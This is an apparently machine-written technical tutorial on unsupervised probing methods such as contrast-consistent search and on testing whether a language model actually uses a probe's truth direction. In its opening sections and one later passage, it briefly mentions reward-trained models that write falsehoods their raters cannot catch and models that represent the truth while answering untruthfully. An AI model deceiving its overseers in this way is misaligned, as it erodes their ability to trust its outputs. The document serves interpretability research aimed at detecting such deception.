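# How to test whether a language model uses a direction found by an unsupervised probe

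## What unsupervised probes find, and what it means for a model to use a direction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain a lot of information about the text. Probing means fitting a small separate classifier to the activations to find out what that information is, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a statement is true. Most probes learn from labelled examples, but an unsupervised probe uses only the structure of the activations. Even if such a probe is quite accurate, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

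Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer computes something from the vectors so far and adds the result to them. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) define the residual stream after a given layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Attention blocks move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. In the mid-sized models they studied, the residual stream vector has several thousand coordinates. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

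A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation $h$ by a weight and sums the results to give a score $\theta^\top h$, usually with a constant $b$ added. The weight vector $\theta$ is the probe direction. The probe projects $h$ onto the line along $\theta$, so the parts of $h$ at right angles to that line don't affect the score.

We will use one example throughout. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two solved cases, a true sentence about Tokyo marked TRUE and a false one about Hanoi marked FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The model completes the line with TRUE or FALSE. Suppose a probe on the residual stream at the full stop after "Canada" finds a direction along which true statements score high and false ones low. Does the word the model prints depend on where the activation lies along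 that direction?

Labelled probes are usually more accurate than unsupervised ones, but their labels come from people, who may be biased or may not know the answer. A probe fitted to human labels may also pick up the model's representation of what humans believe rather than what the model itself takes to be true, as Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) note in *CCS-Lib*, a description of a software package for unsupervised probes. What humans believe and what the model takes to be true coincide on settled facts, so a labelled set of settled facts cannot show which of them the probe has found. This concern is greatest for models that learn from human approval. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model rewarded for text that looks true to its raters may still learn to write falsehoods that the raters cannot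 catch. Labels from the same raters would contain the same mistakes.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known unsupervised probe is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It relies on the logical fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features inside a language model other than truth would have this property, so searching for it might find truth.

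The investigator first builds contrast pairs. For each yes-no question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", the investigator writes two texts, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No". For the cities, a pair could be "Chicago is in Canada" and "Chicago is not in Canada". One text in each pair is true, but the investigator doesn't need to know which. The investigator then runs the model on both texts and records their activations, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$, normally at the last token in some layer.

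The most obvious difference between the two activations has nothing to do with truth: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts from each group its own mean,

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ the average over all the "No" texts. The two groups then no longer form separate clusters. Implementations usually rescale the activations as well, which matters less.

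Next comes the probe itself, a linear score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big).$$

The number $p(x)$ stands for the probability that the text $x$ is true. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over the $n$ pairs:

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big( \underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}} \Big).$$

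The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies it perfectly. The confidence term rules out that solution, because it is zero only if one member of the pair has probability zero. For example, a pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss (consistency plus confidence) of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of $0 + 0.25$. A pair at 0 and 0 has a loss of $1 + 0$, because it implies that neither the statement nor its negation is true. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that again needs no labels.

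To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "Yes":

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac12\big(p(x_i^+) + 1 - p(x_i^-)\big).$$

For the pair at 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.85, and the prediction is "Yes" because 0.85 exceeds one half.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means true. If a probe's probabilities sum to one on every pair, swapping true and false leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose the sign in their evaluations by scoring both readings against the test labels and keeping the better one, which lifts even a random direction above 50% accuracy. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so their conjunction is also false, and the side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the model represents the truth of conjunctions in the same way as that of simple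 statements. In CCS-Lib, Laurito and colleagues instead handle the sign with Platt scaling, which applies an adjustable scale and offset to the probe's score.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had seen most of the datasets in training, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one of the two options, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. So an unlabelled search can recover a good part of what a labelled probe recovers. But nothing in the loss refers to truth, so a low loss does not show that the probe has found truth in particular. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the loss equally well. If a classifier assigns probability 1 to $x_i^+$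 and 0 to $x_i^-$ for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest, both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can express such a classifier or that training will reach it. It does mean that the loss alone does not determine which property the probe finds. In practice, it is often the property most prominent in the activations. A property of this kind that competes with the intended concept is called a distractor feature.

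### Other unsupervised objectives

Simpler methods do nearly as well as CCS. One of them takes the difference $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$ for every pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their top principal component), and splits the pairs at zero. It reached 70.1% in the tests of Burns and colleagues. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a short derivation that explains the closeness. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the projections of the two members of a pair onto a candidate direction. Both have mean zero after the subtraction step, so

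$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The squared terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two members of a pair are on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. A direction along which the differences have high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested k-means with two clusters. It places two centres among the activations, assigns each activation to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The vector between the final centres is a mean difference, which runs from the average activation of one class to that of the other. Here the classes are the two clusters, which serve as guesses at the true labels. Guesses used in place of true labels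 are called pseudo-labels, and any unsupervised probe can supply them.

Cluster normalisation, proposed by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, changes how the data is prepared but not the probe. It averages the two members of each pair, which largely cancels the differences between them, including the difference in truth. It then clusters the averages, which groups texts that share some other prominent property, and normalises the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. Any of the probes above can then run on the normalised data.

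The most recent reworking comes from Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They began by removing one term of the CCS loss at a time, using the model Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, a probe with only the confidence term still reached 98%, while a probe with only the consistency term fell to 70%, and it stayed about that low when they blocked the useless solution by other means. The confidence term, they concluded, has a second effect: it pulls the probe toward directions in which the data vary strongly. What one wants, on their account, is consistency relative to that variation. With the centred activations of the "Yes" texts as the rows of a matrix $X_+$ and those of the "No" texts as the rows of $X_-$, one version of their method takes the eigenvector of

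$$X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+$$

with the most negative eigenvalue. This is the direction along which the members of a pair land, on balance, farthest out on opposite sides of zero. The solution is exact and does not depend on a random start. It matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS gave stable results, and it succeeded in some cases where the top principal component failed: with activations from the full stop, the latter classified 51% of the city statements correctly and the eigenvector 99%. The remaining eigenvalues are informative too. On COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, two of them stood out. The first eigenvector turned out to follow whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and only the second tracked truth, with 70% accuracy.

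All of these objectives depend only on the activations at one layer, not on the model's output. Burns and colleagues present this as a strength, because it lets the method work when the output is false. But it also means that the objectives cannot show whether the model uses a direction. If every layer above the one under study were deleted, the model could no longer produce any output. The activations at that layer would stay the same, though, so each method would return the same direction. Burns and colleagues also note that one can stretch a direction in activation space and rescale the later layers to compensate, which leaves the network's behavior unchanged but may change how directions rank by variance. They therefore also tried a search for two-peaked directions whose result does not depend on scale (70.2% on average), but that search does not use the output either.

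### Decodability, sufficiency and reliance

"The model has a truth direction" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The weakest of these is decodability, which means that a classifier can predict whether a statement is true from the activation's position along the direction. This is a correlation between activations and the world, and accuracy on new examples measures it. Every figure given so far for an unsupervised probe is evidence of decodability.

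To test sufficiency, an investigator moves the activation of the Chicago sentence toward the true end of the direction, lets the later layers run as usual, and checks whether the model switches from FALSE to TRUE. The standard way to move the activation is steering, which replaces $h$ with $h + a\theta$ for a chosen strength $a$ during the forward pass, the single run of the network from input to prediction. A convenient measure of the result is the log-odds of the two words, $\ell = \log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$.

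A model relies on a direction if, in its ordinary processing, the value along the direction affects the output in the way the concept predicts. Such a direction is causally used. Testing for this means removing or replacing the value that is naturally there. Ablation deletes the activation's component along the direction, or fixes it at its average over many texts. An interchange intervention replaces the component with its value on another input, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", so that the substituted value is at least one that the model produces by itself.

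A direction can decode a property well even when adding it to the activations doesn't measurably change the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a linear map to recover a truth value perfectly from the activations, then added the fitted direction to the residual stream at the position where the model predicts its answer. One model, trained by reward, never answered truthfully in the test context without this addition, and it still never did in 1,000 trials at each of four strengths. The strengths were small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of the residual vector, so a larger addition might have had some effect. The direction came from a supervised probe, but the same reasoning applies to unsupervised ones, because fitting without labels doesn't make a direction more likely to affect the model's later computation.

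A direction can also be sufficient to change the output without the model relying on it, which is easier to overlook. The residual stream runs straight through to the output, so some directions, if added in large enough amounts at a middle layer, persist to the end and raise the probability of the word TRUE whatever the statement says. This would happen even if the model never placed anything along that direction at that layer, in which case nothing could be decoded from the direction either. Even when decoding and steering both work, the best direction for one may not be the best for the other, as Sadeghi and Becker found for supervised directions.

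Experiments also differ in how precisely they single out a direction. Before fitting any probe, Marks and Tegmark ran a prompt with a true sentence about Toronto and stored its residual-stream vectors. They then put these vectors one at a time into a run on a false sentence about Chicago, recording $\ell$ after each swap. In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps had a marked effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the vector already encodes the answer. The vectors at the full stop therefore affect the word the model prints, and because the swapped values came from an ordinary input, this is evidence about normal processing. But each swap exchanged thousands of coordinates at once, so the results identify the positions that matter without showing which direction at each position is responsible. An interchange intervention on one direction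 tests this by swapping only the vector's component along that direction.

The size of an effect means little without a scale. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) supplies one by comparing the change with the gap that exists naturally between true and false statements:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\ell_{\text{false, after intervention}} - \ell_{\text{false}}}{\ell_{\text{true}} - \ell_{\text{false}}}.$$

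If the log-odds average $+3$ on true statements and $-3$ on false ones, and an intervention raises the average on false ones to $0$, the NIE is $3/6 = 0.5$. An NIE of 0 means the intervention has no effect, and an NIE of 1 means it reproduces the whole gap. A probe's direction can also be compared with a direction chosen for its causal effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a direction from the outcomes of many interchange interventions, so its training, unlike that of CCS, involves the model's output.

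### Use as one condition among several

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction by asking when a pattern of activations counts as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on questions where one expects the model to know the answer. Coherence means that they are logically consistent and hold up under rephrasing. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model tends to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when determining its output. Herrmann and Levinstein regard CCS as based on a version of coherence, and they hold that coherence alone is too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be as coherent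 as "this is true".

Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal draws on Harding's, which sets three conditions for a language model's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use this information in its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein call the third condition redundant for their purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out. All three accounts treat carrying information and using it as separate conditions and require both.

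To check for use, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend ablating or altering the candidate representation, and they cite Marks and Tegmark's TRUE/FALSE experiments as an example. They explain that truth is harder to test than grammar because changing it has no fixed effect on the output. If one edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". But a deceptive model must represent the facts as accurately as an honest one, and its output will differ. In their hypothetical example, it is raining and the model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity makes the model choose the newspaper, that counts as use, even though the word TRUE appears nowhere. A positive result on the Chicago prompt therefore shows that the model uses the direction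 to label statements, but it may not use it for other tasks.

A careful investigator begins with the easiest tests, which concern decodability. Comparison with a random-probe baseline (the accuracy of untrained random directions with the same preprocessing and the same free choice of sign) shows whether the probe has found anything, and checks for distractor features show whether it has found the intended concept. Transfer to other datasets and contexts tests decodability beyond the data used to fit the probe. Calibration, the match between the probe's probabilities and actual frequencies, also concerns decodability. Agreement between the probe and the model's own answers gives a first, correlational hint about reliance. Steering tests sufficiency. Ablation and interchange interventions test reliance, but they can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Checking for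 this guards against mistaking sufficiency for reliance.

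## Why an accurate probe can find a direction the model does not use

The usual probe objectives do not depend on the later layers. So even a probe that has found truth rather than a distractor feature may have a direction that those layers hardly respond to, for at least three reasons. Nearly all the evidence comes from probes fitted with labels. For CCS, principal components and k-means, one mostly has to infer whether each reason applies from how the method works.

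### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first is one unit higher, on average, for true statements than for false ones. The second has the same average for both, so the mean difference is $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both rise with sentence length. The second coordinate can't separate true from false on its own, but it helps a probe because it shows roughly how much of the first coordinate comes from length, which the probe can then subtract.

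The direction that does this best is the Fisher discriminant, which maximises the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them. To compute it, one multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

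The factor in front doesn't matter, so the score is $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$. It still puts the class averages one unit apart, but its variance within a class is only $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. The AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If both classes follow normal distributions, it is about 0.95 for this probe and 0.76 for the mean difference. No other score does better under these assumptions, and Sadeghi and Becker note that logistic regression has the same direction in the population.

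Suppose that the later layers compute the sum $h_1 + h_2$, and the model prints TRUE when the sum is large. A step of length one along the probe direction changes the sum by $(1 - 0.9)/\sqrt{1.81} \approx 0.07$, while the same step along the mean difference changes it by 1. The negative weight on the second coordinate makes the probe accurate, but it also makes the direction nearly useless for changing the sum. An interchange intervention that replaces an average false statement's component along the probe direction with that of an average true statement also has little effect, moving the sum about 6% of the way from its value for the false statement to its value for the true one.

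This result depends on what the later layers compute. If they computed $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$, cancelling the noise as the probe does, a unit step along the probe direction would change their result by 1.35, compared with 1 for a unit step along the mean difference. Training favours accurate predictions, so a model might well learn to do this. The activations are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which computation a model uses.

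Researchers in brain imaging met this problem earlier, because they too fit linear decoders to many correlated signals. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a property from the signals, from a pattern, the way the signals change when the property changes. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, the researchers convert one into the other because decoders often give weight to sources with no relevant signal, purely to cancel noise. The conversion comes from Haufe and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that multiplying a linear decoder's weights by the covariance of the signals recovers the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker apply it to the Fisher discriminant. With $\Sigma_h$ for the covariance of all activations and $\pi$ for the share of true statements,

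$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu.$$

The bracket is just a number, so the result points along the mean difference. In the example, with equally many true and false statements, the first coordinate has a total variance of 1.25 (1 within the classes and 0.25 between them). Multiplying gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.44\\ 0\end{pmatrix},$$

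and the weight on the second coordinate disappears.

Real models show a similar gap between accuracy and steering, though the examples here all use supervised directions. When Sadeghi and Becker moved step by step from a noise-cancelling probe toward the mean difference, accuracy fell and steering generally improved. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between the system's instruction and another instruction, such as whether to use past or present tense. One logistic regression probe fitted to four kinds of conflict together steered the model less well than the average of four separate probes, even though the two directions were close. Most of the pooled probe's weight came from the conflicts whose activations lay furthest apart, and steering with it moved activations for the other conflicts inefficiently.

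Schouten and Bloem draw much the same distinction for unsupervised probes. They separate the vector perpendicular to the boundary between true and false from the direction in which a statement's activation would have to move to reach that of its negation. They show that the two coincide when the model represents other features at right angles to truth and can differ when it doesn't. They place CCS closest to the first kind, because its consistency term requires a statement and its negation to lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the boundary. To satisfy this, the probe has to cancel whatever the two activations have in common.

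The two-coordinate example shows how much this could matter, though the calculation here is inferred from the objectives, not tested by experiment. Suppose the members of each contrast pair share the same noise, as they would if it came from their common subject and sentence length. Their activations then differ by $\Delta\mu$ or $-\Delta\mu$. The top principal component of these differences is therefore $(1, 0)$, and so is the direction between the two centres when k-means clusters them. The eigenvector method of Schouten and Bloem, applied to the same pairs, returns a direction proportional to $(1, -0.87)$, which is almost the Fisher discriminant. A unit step along it changes the sum $h_1 + h_2$ by only 0.10. CCS should find a similar direction, since the eigenvector method closely reproduces its results on most datasets. Comparing the two members of a pair removes their shared noise, so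 $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.87)$ both classify every pair correctly, and accuracy on contrast pairs would not show that the second hardly affects the sum.

The simpler methods lose their advantage if the noise differs between the members of a pair. With independent noise of the same size, the top principal component of the differences tilts to about $(0.80, 0.60)$. A step along this direction changes the sum by 1.4, more than a step along the mean difference, but much of the change comes from the length-like fluctuation rather than from truth. K-means on single activations would have a similar problem, since it tends to split an elongated cloud across its longest axis. Schouten and Bloem hoped to solve for the boundary and the shift separately, but in their equations the two vectors had to be the same, and they leave separate solutions to future work. An investigator can still take the pseudo-labels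 from CCS and compute the mean difference between the two groups. If the pseudo-labels are mostly right, this estimates the pattern better than the CCS weights do.

### Large weights on low-variance directions

When there are fewer examples than the several thousand coordinates, the within-class covariance matrix has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix before inverting it. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the resulting direction approaches that of the part of the mean difference orthogonal to all variation within classes. Examples of the same class in the fitting data do not differ along this direction, so it separates the classes in that data perfectly, but it may have little to do with anything the model computes.

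Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, a workshop paper, work out why unpenalised probes favour directions of this kind. They study supervised regression probes, which predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, instead of a true-or-false label. Their derivation first rotates the axes to run along the principal components of the activations. The coordinates are then uncorrelated, and the squared error splits into a separate problem for each component. For one component $v$, let $z_j$ be the position of text $j$ along it and $f_j$ the number to predict, both with their means subtracted. The best weight $w$ minimises

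$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

The last term penalises large weights. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda = 0$, and ridge regression uses a positive value. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sum_j z_j f_j}{\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the component and the target in the sample, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along the component.

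A component unrelated to the target still has some chance covariance with it, typically $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Least squares divides this by $\sigma_v^2$, so the weight is typically about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. For example, with 10,000 texts and a target with variance 1, a relevant component with variance 1 and covariance 0.3 receives a weight of 0.3. An irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a chance covariance of about 0.00001, and dividing by $0.001^2$ gives a weight of about 10. The probe direction therefore points almost entirely along the irrelevant component. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because a weight of 10 on values near 0.001 adds only about 0.01 to the score. With a penalty of $\lambda = 100$, the irrelevant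 weight falls to about 0.001 while the relevant one stays near 0.3.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999. They fitted probes to the residual stream at the last token of the name in layer 8. For pairs of people, they then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe direction with the other's, and computed the model's average predicted decade, weighted by its probabilities for the next digit. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between this prediction and the birth decade of the person who supplied the component. The second test used a small four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. For this process, one can calculate the exact probability of each state after any sequence, and what the network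 should then predict.

| Model and direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |
| Toy transformer, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.21 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
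| Toy transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

On birth years, the least-squares probe has by far the lowest probe loss, on a scale where always guessing the average year would score 1. But its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halve that loss, which reduces the typical error from 3.7 decades to about 2.6, so even the best directions give only partial control. The ridge and DAS directions are 26° apart, and this agreement is more informative than the success of either method, because DAS learns from the outcomes of interventions whereas each ridge probe learns only to predict the year. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so an angle of 26° is unlikely to arise by chance. Emneby and colleagues did use the intervention loss to choose the ridge penalty, but only to select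 among about a dozen probes already fitted.

Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored these probes on the same full dataset, which makes least squares look more accurate than it is. By the formula above, each irrelevant component accounts for about $1/n$ of the target's variance by chance. With 4,096 components and 8,000 prompts, chance could account for about half of it. When they held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's loss was 0.27 and 0.28. An ordinary test on new examples would therefore have shown that the least-squares probe for birth years was overfitted.

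Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem on the toy transformer. The least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's loss on held-out sequences (0.00043 against 0.0049), yet interventions along its direction did almost nothing. Chance covariance can't explain the main toy result either, because the data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The covariance along low-variance directions was real, though tiny, and Emneby and colleagues do not settle where it came from. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation, about $10^{-9}$, would be below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for activations of ordinary size, so the probe may have been using rounding errors that happened to depend on the sequence. If so, this is an extreme case, and the birth-year result is a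 better guide to what happens in practice.

The null result is partly due to the small variance along the least-squares direction. Judging by the standard deviations, a swap along this direction in Llama-2-7B moves the activation only about a twentieth as far as a swap along the DAS direction. This is appropriate for a test of reliance, because the later layers receive only such small differences in ordinary processing, but it does not show that a much larger push along the same direction would have no effect. Emneby and colleagues also considered whether many directions that do nothing alone might matter in combination. They used DAS to search among the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights and found no effective direction, but those components account for only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

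On birth years, the intervention loss fell as the penalty grew and then rose again, so more regularisation isn't always better. For very large penalties, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target, so for a two-class label the probe direction becomes the mean difference. The largest principal component in Llama-2-7B had a variance of 25,570, so its chance covariance with the birth year would be about $160/\sqrt{8000} \approx 1.8$. The ridge direction had a variance of 3.8, so its covariance with the year would be only slightly larger even if it predicted the year perfectly. Over-penalised probes therefore probably pick up noise from the highest-variance components, and mean differences from small samples could have the same problem.

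CCS uses neither least squares nor a target, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But its consistency term has a similar weakness, because a direction along which nothing varies satisfies it. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on IMDB film reviews with this term alone, the directions had almost no component in the highest-variance subspace. With only the confidence term, the directions had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first principal component. The full loss gives directions between these two, so CCS should avoid the most severe form of this weakness.

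The protection is probably incomplete, because a CCS probe can also give confident outputs along a low-variance direction if its weights are very large. With fewer texts than coordinates, such weights usually exist for almost any even division of the pairs into "Yes" and "No". This is also an inference, and one result suggests that it mattered little in practice. Schouten and Bloem restricted CCS to weight vectors of length one and removed all directions in which the training data didn't vary, and accuracy on the five datasets they tried stayed within a percentage point of ordinary CCS. Another risk arises if an investigator divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting. Low-variance coordinates then count as much as any other, and converting the weights back to the original space means dividing by the standard deviation again.

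This problem affects principal components least, because they maximise variance. K-means is similar, since the distances between activations depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance. Both methods can instead miss a truth direction with moderate variance. On the city statements, for example, the top principal component at the full stop failed, but the second classified 97% correctly. High variance also isn't evidence that the model uses a direction. The ridge direction that worked best on birth years largely excluded the top principal component, even though that component had about 6,700 times as much variance.

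### Directions to which later layers barely respond

A direction can avoid both problems with the weights and still have little effect, because the later layers respond strongly to some changes in the residual stream and barely to others. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a cosine of 0.20, an angle of about 78°, between a direction for detecting made-up entities and one for influencing the model's answers. One of their models had this geometry but still refused by default to answer questions about such entities, so the angle alone doesn't determine what a model does.

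Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive what the effect of a small step along a direction depends on. Just before it outputs probabilities, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in each logit per small change in each coordinate of the activation, so that a step $v$ changes the logits by about $Jv$. Let $r_c$ be a vector with 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for the rest. The total probability of the concept's tokens then changes by approximately

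$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_c, Jv) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r_c)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

The standard deviations and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Suppose that on the Chicago prompt the model gives TRUE a probability of 0.3 and FALSE a probability of 0.7, and that a step raises the logit of TRUE by 0.1 and leaves the logit of FALSE unchanged. Capacity is then 0.046, responsiveness 0.46 and alignment 1, so the probability of TRUE rises by about 0.021.

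Capacity measures how much the step changes the output at all. It is zero if no logit changes, and also if all logits rise equally, because softmax then returns the same probabilities. To measure how widely capacity spreads over directions, Shafran and Geva computed the matrix

$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the squared capacity along its eigenvectors. They summarised these as an effective number of dimensions, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero. Across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the median was between 23 and 47, only about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. The number was lowest in early layers, and the directions changed from one context to the next. It describes how concentrated the sensitivity is, so directions outside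 the most sensitive ones can still have small effects.

Directions from supervised probes had 38% more capacity than random ones, while mean differences had 90% more. This is consistent with the noise cancellation argument but doesn't show that noise cancellation is the cause.

Responsiveness depends on the context rather than the direction. If TRUE is the only token that counts, responsiveness is 0.5 when TRUE has probability 0.5 and 0.1 when TRUE has probability 0.01. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as steered text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. So if the model would hardly ever print TRUE or FALSE in some context, a null result there is only weak evidence that the model does not use the direction. Measuring the log-odds $\ell$ between the two words avoids much of this problem, because the difference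 in their logits can change even when both are improbable.

For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most promote a given concept. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. They also measured alignment, which is the correlation between the changes in the logits and the tokens that express the concept. If alignment is negative, a step meant to promote the concept suppresses it. A direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the alignment of the context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

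A direction's effect also depends on its position in the text. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had over three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment with a "green" direction was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The estimated effect on the probability of "green" was 3.2 times as large at that word as at the final position. A truth direction that is accurate at the full stop after "Canada" could therefore have little effect at the end of the prompt, or the reverse.

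To test each factor separately, Shafran and Geva steered the models along mean differences for 50 concepts in 16,000 contexts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. These experiments added a vector, so they measure whether moving activations along a direction is sufficient to change the output. Whether the model relies on the direction also depends on how far activations naturally vary along it. Later layers may respond weakly to each unit of change and still depend on the direction if activations vary along it by many units.

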